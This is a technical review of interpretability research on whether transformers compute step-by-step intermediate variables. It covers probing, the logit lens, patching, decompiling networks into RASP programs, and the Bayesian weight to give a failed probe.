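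Probes could read whether an object had been removed from a particular box, both at the object's name and at the box number in the removal sentence. Tang and colleagues then erased this information from the activations, one layer at a time. Erasing it at the object's name in early layers brought the removed object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model therefore relies on a tag attached to the object. The box-specific information is another variable that a probe can read but that the tested behaviour does not depend on.

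This account predicts errors that the original dataset could not reveal. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of problem, 300 of each, and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object, as though the text had removed it from every box.

| New problem | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes it from one | 56% | 27% |
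| The text removes an object and later puts it in a box again | 62% | 1% |

A program that updates a table would handle the second and third kinds correctly, so errors on them are evidence against such a program that doesn't depend on a probe. Errors on the first kind are weaker evidence because those problems contain an impossible instruction. Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's errors on the first kind of problem and 73% on the second, but only 24% on the third. Solving the third kind also requires knowing which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost always got these problems right, so it must use some information about order that the tag alone doesn't provide.

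### Why the permutation networks differ

Li and colleagues found that networks trained on permutations combine the steps in successive layers, as in an associative scan. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because each operation in the text names the object it affects. The permutation 42315 moves whichever object is in first place, so its effect on a particular object depends on the earlier permutations. By contrast, "Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1" puts the coin in Box 1 regardless of the earlier operations.

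The theory of shortcuts supports this explanation. In the original task, each object's location behaves like one of the memories in that theory, so a model can find the coin by looking up the latest operation that names it. This method is correct and skips all the earlier states. CodeLlama-13B doesn't follow even this method reliably, since it often loses track of objects after they are put back.

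Training could also contribute to the difference. The permutation networks had to output the state at every position, while ordinary text rarely lists the contents of every box after every sentence.

### Two-step questions and the logit lens

A model can also leave out the expected value when there are only two steps, whereas the box problems can involve many updates. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied questions of the form $g(f(x))$. For example, if $f$ gives a film's director and $g$ gives a person's birth year, *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. The candidate program computes the intermediate variable $f(x)$, here the director, and then applies $g$ to it.

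Each prompt contained ten example inputs with their final answers, followed by a new input, without naming either step. Khandelwal and Pavlick focused on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and on questions where the model could also answer each step separately. Of their 18 tasks, 12 had at least ten questions on which the model got both steps and the combined answer right.

They looked for $f(x)$ with the logit lens, which Liang and Pan also used. A language model normally produces its prediction by rescaling the last layer's vector and multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operations to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

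$$\tilde{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the signal for each variable by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if its token has the highest score, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on. At each layer, they took the highest reciprocal rank over the positions of the question.

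When the task was to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the lens clearly showed the intermediate variable. For "bogus", the program goes through "authentic" to "auténtico", and the English antonym typically appeared before the Spanish word. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this a compositional mechanism. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no sign of the director before the year appeared, which they call a direct mechanism.

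Nearly every example of the antonym task had the compositional pattern, and almost every example of the film task had the direct one. Across all the tasks, the signal for the intermediate variable was either very weak (below 0.1) or strong (at least 0.5) in 82% of examples. Similar programs did not always produce similar patterns. For example, adding 10 to a number and doubling the result produced a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling.

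The strength of the signal only weakly predicted accuracy across tasks ($r^2 = 0.22$). The model often answered correctly when no intermediate variable was visible. It also gave wrong answers when the variable was visible, so computing $f(x)$ does not ensure that the second step succeeds.

### How one shift can replace two steps

The signal was much more closely related to the geometry of the model's vocabulary. A language model has an embedding for each input token, the vector with which the residual stream begins, and an output vector for each token it can predict. Write $e(x)$ for the average embedding of the input's tokens and $u(y)$ for the output vector of the answer's first token. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a single vector $b$ could connect the two for a whole task:

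$$u(g(f(x))) \approx e(x) + b$$

In geometry, this shift by a fixed amount is called a translation. They fitted the shift on 100 examples of each task, then measured how closely the shifted inputs pointed towards the correct answers on the remaining examples. The better the shift worked, the weaker the signal for the intermediate variable tended to be, with an $r^2$ of 0.65. The average $r^2$ over all the models they tested was 0.66.

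A model doesn't need to compute $f(x)$, the film's director, if adding a fixed vector $b$ to the film's embedding gives the output vector of the director's birth year. Suppose the embeddings of two films are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and $b$ is (3, 1). Adding $b$ gives (4, 1) and (3, 3). If these are the output vectors of the two directors' birth years, the model can produce both answers without computing either director, so it has fused $f$ and $g$ into one operation.

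However, the correlation doesn't show that the model adds such a vector. The measure of fit may also be too generous, because the output vectors for different years may lie close together. A shift that lands somewhere among them would then score well without selecting the right year. The model would still need a further computation to choose the year, and that computation might involve the director.

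### What the logit lens may have missed

The logit lens can miss a variable that the model represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that the lens assumes the same coordinates in all layers, although a model may encode a concept differently in its earlier layers. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this by estimating the average effect of an activation at a given layer on later predictions. With this method, Anthropic found the intermediate steps of a maths problem in the right order inside Claude.

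Names also complicate the comparison, because Khandelwal and Pavlick represented each variable by its first token and so looked for a director mainly through the start of the name, such as "Martin". A model could identify Scorsese without being close to predicting "Martin". An antonym is usually a single common word, which is easier to detect with the lens. The lens could therefore account for some of the contrast between the film and antonym tasks.

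Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a second decoder, a type of patchscope. It inserts an activation into a separate prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, and the model's remaining layers then tend to output the token that the activation encodes. Tasks that had shown a compositional pattern generally still showed it, but the correlation with the geometry of the vocabulary fell to 0.30. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the logit lens is better suited to these variables. Alternatively, the original correlation may have been partly due to the method, since both the lens and the measure of fit use the model's output vectors.

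The second decoder can also miss information that is present in an activation. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to look for the final answers to short Python programs in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's activations. On average, the earliest activation from which a linear probe could read the answer came 10.7 layers, or over a third of the model's depth, before the earliest one from which the model's remaining layers could produce it. A probe trained to recognise directors might likewise succeed where both of Khandelwal and Pavlick's decoders fail.

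Their interventions give stronger evidence, but mostly for the compositional mechanism. They inserted an activation from a run of the antonym-to-German task into a run of the antonym-to-Spanish task on a different word. This lowered the score of the original Spanish answer and raised the score of the Spanish translation of the other word's antonym. Since the first run was producing German, the Spanish translation indicates that the second run translated the inserted antonym itself. The effects were weaker in examples with a direct pattern.

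This method needs two tasks that share the same first step, and no other task in the set starts by finding a film's director, so the patches don't test the clearest example of the direct mechanism. In the other direct examples, Khandelwal and Pavlick inserted the activation where compositional examples usually hold the variable, so they could have missed a variable stored elsewhere. The evidence that the model computes the antonym is therefore stronger than the evidence that it answers without first identifying the director.

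Pretrained models don't always skip the intermediate step on factual questions. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B examples that paired places with the capitals of their countries, without naming the countries. With enough examples, the model appeared to infer the unstated country first, and a small number of attention heads carried out most of this inference.

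### Memorised answers

A model that had memorised the pair "*Cape Fear*, 1942" could also answer without representing Scorsese. The logit lens would show the same pattern as for a shift. Unlike a memorised pair, though, a shift that captures a real regularity can give the right answer for a new film. Khandelwal and Pavlick associate the direct mechanism with memorisation, but they did not test which answers the model had memorised.

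In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data, so they could separate memorised answers from computed ones. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts that linked one entity to another. The training data contained all the individual facts but only some of the two-step combinations. The network first learned almost all the training combinations while failing on new ones. It learned to answer new combinations only after much more training.

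Zhang and colleagues tested whether the network had a reusable representation of the intermediate entity. In a two-step question, they replaced the entity's activation with one from a different fact about the same entity. If the network represents the entity the same way in both contexts, its answer should not change. Early in training, the answer usually changed. Later it stayed the same more often, and accuracy on new combinations also rose.

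During the early phase, the network answered familiar questions correctly without a consistent intermediate variable. A researcher who tested it only on those questions could mistake memorisation for a general direct method. Testing new combinations would distinguish the two, but for a pretrained model it is hard to know which combinations the training text contained.

Even the fully trained network could not use a fact as the second step if it had seen that fact only on its own. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a similar failure and addresses it by adding training examples that map each intermediate entity to itself. These examples helped the network connect the result of the first step to the input of the second.

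Khandelwal and Pavlick found that, depending on the task, Llama 3 failed on between 20% and 100% of the combined questions for which it answered both steps correctly on their own. These failures would fit either a model that has memorised only some of the combined answers or one that composes the steps unreliably.

### Whether longer problems use more layers

If a model works through a problem step by step across its layers, longer problems should need more layers. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories about family relationships. A two-step story might say that Ana has a son, Ben, and that Ben has a sister, Cara, and ask what Cara is to Ana. The stories had chains of two to ten relationships, and every answer was a single token, such as "daughter".

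Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to several families of pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at about the same layer for short and long stories. In some of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it emerged several layers earlier for short stories. Two earlier studies found no such adaptation, and Curth and colleagues attribute the difference in findings partly to those studies' less precise measures of difficulty.

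They also changed one relationship in a story and restored the original activations at one position and layer at a time. In longer stories, information about the changed relationship generally began to spread to other positions at an earlier layer. In stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters, this information also reached the final position earlier on average. So the models did not simply start every story at the same layer and finish the longer ones later.

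These results give limited support to a step-by-step program. Combining ten relationships one at a time takes nine steps, while combining neighbouring ones in pairs takes four rounds. Both methods use more layers for longer stories, and the experiment did not identify the intermediate relationships that would distinguish them. Pretrained models also gave wrong answers for many of the longer stories, so a late rise in the correct answer's score may partly reflect uncertainty.

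Curth and colleagues found clearer use of depth when they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated all the weights, the correct answer emerged in later layers for longer stories, especially in larger models. Patching showed that information about earlier relationships passed through the words for later ones. This suggests that the models began combining relationships before they reached the question. Tang and colleagues did not find this in the box task. A family relationship at the end of a chain depends on every link, so looking up the latest mention of a person isn't enough.

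The models with fully updated weights showed the clearest increase in depth, but they lost accuracy on stories with 11 to 15 relationships, which were longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues adjusted only the attention weights in other models, using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. These models kept their accuracy on the longer stories. Their correct answers emerged at about the same layer whatever the length of the story, although patching showed that longer stories still spread the exchange of information over more layers. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models may have learned to use all their layers on the training stories, which left none for longer ones.

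## Networks in which the program's variables can be found or are known

Results from pretrained language models are hard to interpret because nobody knows which program, if any, the model runs. Small networks allow firmer conclusions. Researchers have turned some trained transformers into readable programs and checked that each program behaves like its transformer. They have also tested their methods on networks whose variables they already knew.

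### Translating a trained transformer into a program

Huang and colleagues derive a program from a transformer's weights. They write it in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a version of RASP in which attention gives each position a graded weight, as in a real transformer.

The first stage translates the network without changing its behaviour. The residual stream begins as the sum of a token vector and a position vector, which D-RASP keeps separate as two variables, `token` and `pos`. An attention score in the first layer then splits into four terms, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The head's output splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions. Repeating this layer by layer gives each route through the attention heads its own variable.

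The split works only if the operations along each route are linear. Layer normalisation is not, because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor with a negligible effect on the network's output:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

They prove that if the replacement is exact, a transformer of the GPT-2 type has a D-RASP program with the same output on every input. A linear map also turns the program's variables into the residual stream at each layer. There need not be a linear map in the other direction, so a linear probe may be unable to read every variable of a correct program. For example, one of their networks has a residual stream of 64 numbers, but a variable that records its tokens needs about 150.

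The translated programs are usually far too long to read. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network translated to 56 lines and a four-layer network to 16,201,616. The second stage shortens the programs by causal intervention. An optimiser searches for the largest set of places where an operation can read a constant instead of a variable while the network's predictions stay nearly unchanged. The method then tries to replace the remaining learned operations with standard ones, such as "select the previous position". Both programs for the most frequent symbol shrank to three lines, which count the symbols and output the most frequent one.

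Huang and colleagues measure agreement by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position scored in training. They count a match accuracy of at least 90% as a success, and the recovered programs averaged 95%. The program is compared with the network's answers rather than the correct ones, so it has to reproduce the network's mistakes too.

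### Which networks gave short programs

The networks learned from inputs of up to 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, the table shows the results for the network that performed best on longer inputs. "Accurate" means at least 90% correct on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Tasks | Accurate on long inputs | Short program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol; majority of bits; three interleaved majorities; sorting; counting upwards; copying without repeated tokens, forwards or backwards; copying without repeated pairs | Yes | Yes |
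| Copying with repeats; parity; binary addition | No | No |
| 9 formal languages | Yes | Yes |
| 5 formal languages | Yes | No |
| 3 formal languages | No | No |

The four-line counting program computes parity, but the best parity network got only 93.9% of the answers right at the lengths it had trained on and 63.2% at the longest. The method could hardly have recovered that program from a network that made so many mistakes.

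Theorists had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. These results support that link, but part of it comes from the test itself. The method tried to match each network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a short program is unlikely to match a network that becomes erratic after 50. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs, and repeated the procedure on only the shorter inputs. The method then matched three of the networks but still failed on the other three. So it can fail to find a short program even in a network that is right on nearly every familiar input.

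The five languages in the fourth row need a different explanation. Those networks were perfect at every length tested, but their answers changed when a constant replaced the divisor in layer normalisation. Normalisation can be part of the computation, as it is in Wen and colleagues' proof about bracket matching. These failures show that the assumption of a constant divisor was wrong for those networks, and a readable program might exist in another language. One of the five tasks is equivalent to a simple memory, which, according to theory, the related language C-RASP cannot express.

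The link between handling long inputs and giving a program was also weaker when training was repeated from ten random starting points. For copying without repeated pairs, all ten networks handled long inputs, but only seven gave programs. For the interleaved majorities, none of the ten did well on long inputs, yet two gave programs.

### A recovered program for nested brackets

One of the shortest programs comes from a one-layer network that reads strings with a single type of bracket, nested at most four deep. The letter `a` stands for an opening bracket and `b` for a closing one. After each symbol, the network outputs which symbols could come next.

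```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so attention spreads evenly over everything read so far. The variable `a1` therefore holds three fractions, for the marker at the start of the string, for `a` and for `b`. In the second line, the MLP turns these fractions into a score for each possible next symbol. The third line passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth permits every symbol with a positive score. For the string `aabb`, the values are:

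| Read so far | Start marker | `a` | `aa` | `aab` | `aabb` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of start markers | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Fraction of `a` | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Fraction of `b` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Depth (not in the program) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Permitted next | `a`, end | `a`, `b` | `a`, `b` | `a`, `b` | `a`, end |

The second line is still a learned function, which Huang and colleagues interpreted by trying it on 11 sample inputs. It permits `b` when the fraction of `a` exceeds the fraction of `b`, and permits the string to end when the two fractions are equal. It permits `a` when the difference between these fractions is less than four times the fraction of start markers. There is only one start marker, so this comparison checks whether the depth is below four.

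The recovered program has no depth counter that goes up at every `a` and down at every `b`, though most people would probably write the program with one. The depth equals the difference between the two bracket fractions, divided by the fraction of start markers, and a linear probe on `a1` cannot do that division. The network has recoded the depth, much as the averaging network for parity recoded its count. It also fuses computing the depth and comparing it to the limit into one step, and it doesn't use the depth at one position to find the depth at the next. A researcher who looked for a step-by-step counter would be wrong about how the network works, but right that the difference between opening and closing brackets decides the answer.

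The program also varies between networks. For depth limits of 2 and 12, the recovered programs give opening and closing brackets unequal weights in the average, which complicates the later steps. The network for a limit of 3 failed the normalisation test.

The program for copying a list without repeated tokens was much closer to what a person would write, and theorists had already proposed it. It first labels each position with the token before it. To continue a copy of 14, 23, 6, 9 after writing 23, it finds the position labelled 23 and copies the token there, which is 6. This mechanism is called an induction head.

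Sorting falls between the two. The sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled into weights counts how many tokens are smaller than each one, which gives that token's place in the sorted list. The program from the trained network has no variable for that place. For example, after writing 9, it looks for the smallest number above 9 in the input and writes that next. However, the tasks differ because the trained network writes its answer one number at a time, while the compiled one produces the whole list at once.

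Reading these programs still takes human judgement. Standard operations replaced only 34% of the attention selectors, 30% of the output projections and 19% of the MLP operations. To understand the rest, a person has to inspect the learned matrices or try out the learned functions.

### Compiled programs and what compression did to them

Researchers first obtained transformers with fully known programs by building them. The compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023 gives every variable of a RASP program its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to the others'. This is convenient but wasteful, so they also tested compiled networks with a smaller residual stream.

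They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Training penalised both wrong outputs and any departure from the original network's results after each layer, which pushed the network to keep the program's variables as well as its answers.

The first program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Its residual stream shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with no real loss of accuracy. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables that the program needs mostly kept their own dimensions, and the inputs for the other letters disappeared. The variable that records the input token x came to share part of its space with a variable, computed later, that indicates whether the token is x. The two carry nearly the same information, so the overlap does little harm to the program, but intervening on one would disturb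 the other.

Compression changed the form of a variable in the sorting program. The compiled network stores each token's place in the sorted list as a row of zeros with a single 1. For the input 10, 15, 4, 9, the place of 10 is 2 (counting from 0), stored as 0, 0, 1, 0. The compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to this variable, which the compressed network seemed to store as a number along a single dimension. Ordinary training doesn't penalise such changes. A test that looked for a separate direction for each place would have missed the variable, even though the program's steps were apparently intact.

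### States built into a network and states left to training

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, trained networks on one arithmetic task both with and without a built-in program. The inputs are four numbers from 0 to 15, and the program computes two intermediate states and an answer:

$$z_2 = (a+b+c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5z_2+d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8$$

In the engineered networks, one module computes $z_2$, a second computes $z_3$ from only $z_2$ and $d$, and the last computes the answer from only $z_3$. The network therefore cannot bypass either state to produce the answer, and training rewarded the correct value of both. Belay built one version from simple feed-forward modules and another from transformer modules.

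Adding 8 to $z_2$, modulo 16, should change $z_3$ but not the answer. For the inputs 1, 1, 2, 1, $z_2$ is 4, $z_3$ is 5 and the answer is 5. Replacing $z_2$ with 12 changes $z_3$ to 13, which still gives the answer 5. All five feed-forward networks and all three transformers tested in this way responded as predicted to this change and to others that should alter the answer. The main purpose of the study was to leave a detectable trace of $z_2$ in generated text, and this succeeded in all 128 pairs of runs in each final test.

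Belay also trained three ordinary four-layer transformers on the answers alone. All three got every test question right. In one of them, Belay trained linear probes at five token positions after each of the four layers, 20 places in all:

| What the probe had to predict | Chance | Best accuracy | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_2$, with 16 possible values | 6.25% | 23.80% | 70% |
| $z_2 \bmod 8$, the part that the answer needs | 12.5% | 45.54% | 90% |
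| Which of the two values with that remainder | 50% | 50.39% | 75% |

The last row is the least surprising, because the answer is the same for $z_2 = 4$ and $z_2 = 12$, so training didn't reward the network for distinguishing them. If the network kept only the state's remainder modulo 8, a probe that read the remainder perfectly would still score only about 50% in the first row. The probe scored 23.80%, which is close to half of 45.54%, as it would be if the probe picked up some of the remainder and guessed the rest.

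The remainder itself was very hard to read, which coarsening doesn't explain. The network may not need it, because the answer also equals $(5(a+b+c)+d) \bmod 8$. For the inputs 1, 1, 2, 1, that is 21 modulo 8, which is 5. A network could form this weighted sum and take a single remainder, skipping $z_2$. Or it could hold $z_2 \bmod 8$ in a form that no linear probe can read. Belay didn't distinguish these possibilities. He ended the experiment before any patching because the scores were low, and he didn't probe the other two transformers. He describes the result as a limited negative finding and notes that the information might be spread out or encoded non-linearly.

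The difference between the two kinds of network also has more than one possible cause. The engineered networks had both a forced route and direct training on the states, so the experiment cannot show whether either alone would have been enough.

### Hidden states with a known transition law

In some tasks, even the ideal solution doesn't contain the true state. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) generated sequences from hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. In these models, an unseen state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. From the first state, for example, the process stayed there with probability 0.7, moved to the second with probability 0.2 and moved to the third with probability 0.1. Small two-layer transformers learned to predict the next symbol from the earlier symbols alone.

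X kept the transition probabilities fixed and varied how clearly the symbols revealed the state. The first state emitted its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard version. Even an ideal predictor cannot be sure of the state in any version, so it keeps a belief, which is the probability of each state given the symbols so far.

The candidate program is simpler than that and holds one of four states at a time. To test it, X sorted the activations after the second layer into four clusters, used some of the labelled data to match the clusters to the true states, and then fixed the clusters. On new sequences, X counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another and compared the resulting table, $\hat{T}$, with the true one, $T$:

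$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(T_i \,\|\, \hat{T}_i\right)$$

Here $T_i$ is the row of probabilities for leaving state $i$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 when they are identical.

| Transition error | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained networks | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
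| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The trained networks did well in the easy version, but the untrained networks did almost as well, because the symbols contain so much information about the state that even random weights preserve it. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version. These results replace those in a May 2026 version of the paper, and X added the comparison with untrained networks in the revision.

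Two interventions tested whether the clusters affect predictions. The first replaced an activation with one from another sequence, and compared replacements from the same cluster with replacements from a different one. The second replaced the activation at one position with the centre of a chosen state's cluster, then measured how far the network's prediction was from the true symbol probabilities for that state.

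| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra change in output from a different-cluster donor | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Distance from target, no replacement | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Distance from target, correct centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Distance from target, wrong centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium versions, only the correct centre moved the prediction towards its target. In the hard version, both centres helped about equally, so the choice of state made no detectable difference. Linear probes recovered the ideal belief fairly well in the hard version, with an $R^2$ of 0.777. But probes on untrained networks did just as well, and a probe given only the last four symbols did better, because the recent input largely determines the belief.

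X suggests that the networks in the hard version may use a smoother representation that doesn't divide into four regions. The networks may also have learned very little. Training could stop once the average loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible. The published probabilities imply that even knowing the hidden state exactly would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats over always giving the overall symbol frequencies, so a network could meet the target without using the earlier symbols. The hard version is therefore weak evidence about how a competent network represents an uncertain state.

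### How far the results extend

The recovered programs come from small GPT-2-style networks that each learned one task. The method relies on how these networks encode positions, and most current language models encode them differently. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training text is so varied, but they consider it plausible that a model contains small programs for particular tasks. Other researchers have found that language models contain induction heads, which do essentially what the recovered copying program does. Nobody has yet used the method to look for other such programs in a language model.

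Tests on networks with known variables can expose a bad method better than they can confirm a good one. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar, because those networks keep their variables separate and trained networks may not. X's clustering method also received the correct number of states in advance and used true labels to name them, and this information would be missing elsewhere. X makes no claim about state machines in large language models.

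The link with length generalisation may be the easiest result to apply to language models, because checking it requires no access to a model's activations. If a language model's accuracy collapses on longer versions of a problem, a short program that works at every length is probably the wrong description of the model. Success on longer versions is weaker evidence for such a program, since several of the small networks were accurate at every length tested and still yielded no such program.

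## What a failed probe implies about the program

A researcher who rejects a program because a probe failed infers first that the network doesn't hold the probed variable, and then that a network without that variable cannot be running the program. Either inference can be wrong, and each needs its own evidence.

### Why a probe can miss a variable

A probe usually reads the residual stream at one position after one layer, and the variable may be somewhere else, as with the digit pairs in the successful multiplication network and the box contents in CodeLlama-13B. A variable can also exist only in an MLP's hidden units, or be split between two positions so that neither vector contains all of it.

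Probing every layer and position reduces this risk but makes false positives more likely. A 12-layer network that reads 100 tokens has 1,200 combinations of layer and position. If a probe for an absent variable has a 1% chance of passing at each one, about 12 will pass by chance. The researcher can guard against this by choosing the best combinations on one set of inputs and confirming them on another.

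The probe may also have too little data. For a residual stream of 768 numbers, a linear probe for the 120 arrangements of five objects has $120 \times 769 = 92{,}280$ weights to fit. With 1,200 training examples, each arrangement appears only about ten times, so the probe can fit those examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. A large gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new inputs suggests this problem. The researcher can then double the data and train the probe again. If accuracy on new inputs rises, the probe may still succeed with more data.

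More data won't help if the network holds the variable in a code that the probe cannot read.

### Four states at the corners of a square

Suppose that a network tracks four states, A, B, C and D, and stores them as the corners of a square. Going round the square, the states alternate between even and odd parity, so each diagonal joins two states of the same parity. A four-way linear probe can give each state a score by multiplying the network's vector, coordinate by coordinate, with that state's corner and adding the results:

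| State | Vector | Parity | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | even | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 1) | odd | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | (−1, −1) | even | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | (1, −1) | odd | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The correct state always has the highest score, so the probe identifies every state correctly. A linear probe for parity would need weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $w \cdot h + b$ positive for A and C and negative for B and D. The vectors for A and C cancel when added, as do those for B and D, so each pair's scores sum to $2b$. This sum must be positive for the first pair and negative for the second, so no linear probe can classify parity correctly for all four states.

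The best possible line classifies three of the four corners correctly. Logistic regression, a common way to fit such a probe, does worse when the states are equally frequent. Opposite corners have canceling effects on the probe's weights, so the fitted probe assigns probability 1/2 to both even and odd on every input. Parity then looks completely absent, although the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every even state and −1 for every odd one.

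Other variables are easy to read from the same square. The first coordinate separates A and D from B and C, and the second separates A and B from C and D. A candidate program that used these two bits to represent the states would pass its probes, while one that used parity would fail, even though the four vectors are the same.

This failure depends on the states occupying too few dimensions. If the network added a third coordinate that raised A and C above B and D, a plane could separate the two parities. In general, when the vectors for $k$ states span $k-1$ dimensions, a linear probe can separate any group of states from the rest. Li and colleagues found that in some of their networks, a probe could read the state but not its parity. This suggests that those networks pack their states into fewer than $k-1$ dimensions, or separate the parities too weakly for the probe to detect.

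### Why a stronger probe doesn't settle the matter

A probe with a hidden layer could multiply the two coordinates and read the parity, but it could also compute variables that the network never computes. Suppose attention has collected the raw bits 1, 0, 1, 1 at one position and kept them in separate coordinates. A probe with enough hidden units can compute the third state bit from the first three bits, so its success shows only that the input is still present at that position.

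Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to reading a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to account for a probe's power, such as training the same probe on arbitrary labels to measure how much it can memorise, or reporting how accuracy rises with the probe's complexity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider the debate unresolved and show that causal tests face the same problem.

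A more flexible kind of patching uses an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates without losing information. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to a variable of the program, replaces them with values from another input, and converts the result back into activations. The network then finishes its computation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network's answer matches the one the program would give. A search method usually trains the map to maximize this share.

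Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, an alignment exists between any program for a task and any network that solves the task, provided that four further conditions hold:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some choice of activations produces each possible answer.
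- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the program's variables.

A perfect score under an unrestricted map therefore doesn't favour one program over another. Sutter and colleagues also found high scores in networks that could not do the task. One of their tests used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The candidate program's only intermediate variable records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned this program perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

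Training rewards the map whenever the network gives the program's answer, so a powerful map can learn which activations push the network towards each answer and do most of the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues found that one map had low accuracy on names absent from its training data. Testing a map on new values is therefore a useful check, though in other experiments they found that learned maps did generalise to new inputs.

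One of their failures is just as relevant to a missing variable. On a task of deciding whether pairs of vectors match, they tested a program that copies the first vector to an intermediate variable. Every type of map, including the non-linear ones, scored about 50%. Further experiments suggested that the network held the first vector but the map lacked the capacity to isolate it.

Linear methods can miss variables that a network uses, but a method that allows any encoding can find variables in every network. There is no known rule for how much to restrict the encodings. Researchers can at least decide which encodings to allow before seeing the results, and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

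### How much a failure should lower belief

The weight of a failed probe depends on how often the probe would have succeeded if the variable were present. Write $d$ for this detection rate and $f$ for the probability that the probe fails when the variable is absent. If the researcher's prior belief that the variable is present is $p$, then after a failure it should be

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)f}$$

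Take a prior of 0.5 and an $f$ of 0.7. The value of $f$ is below 1 because a probe sometimes succeeds by computing the variable itself or by reading something correlated with it. These numbers are only illustrative. If the probe detects a present variable 90% of the time, a failure lowers the belief to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 0.125$$

If it detects a present variable only half the time, the belief falls to about 0.42.

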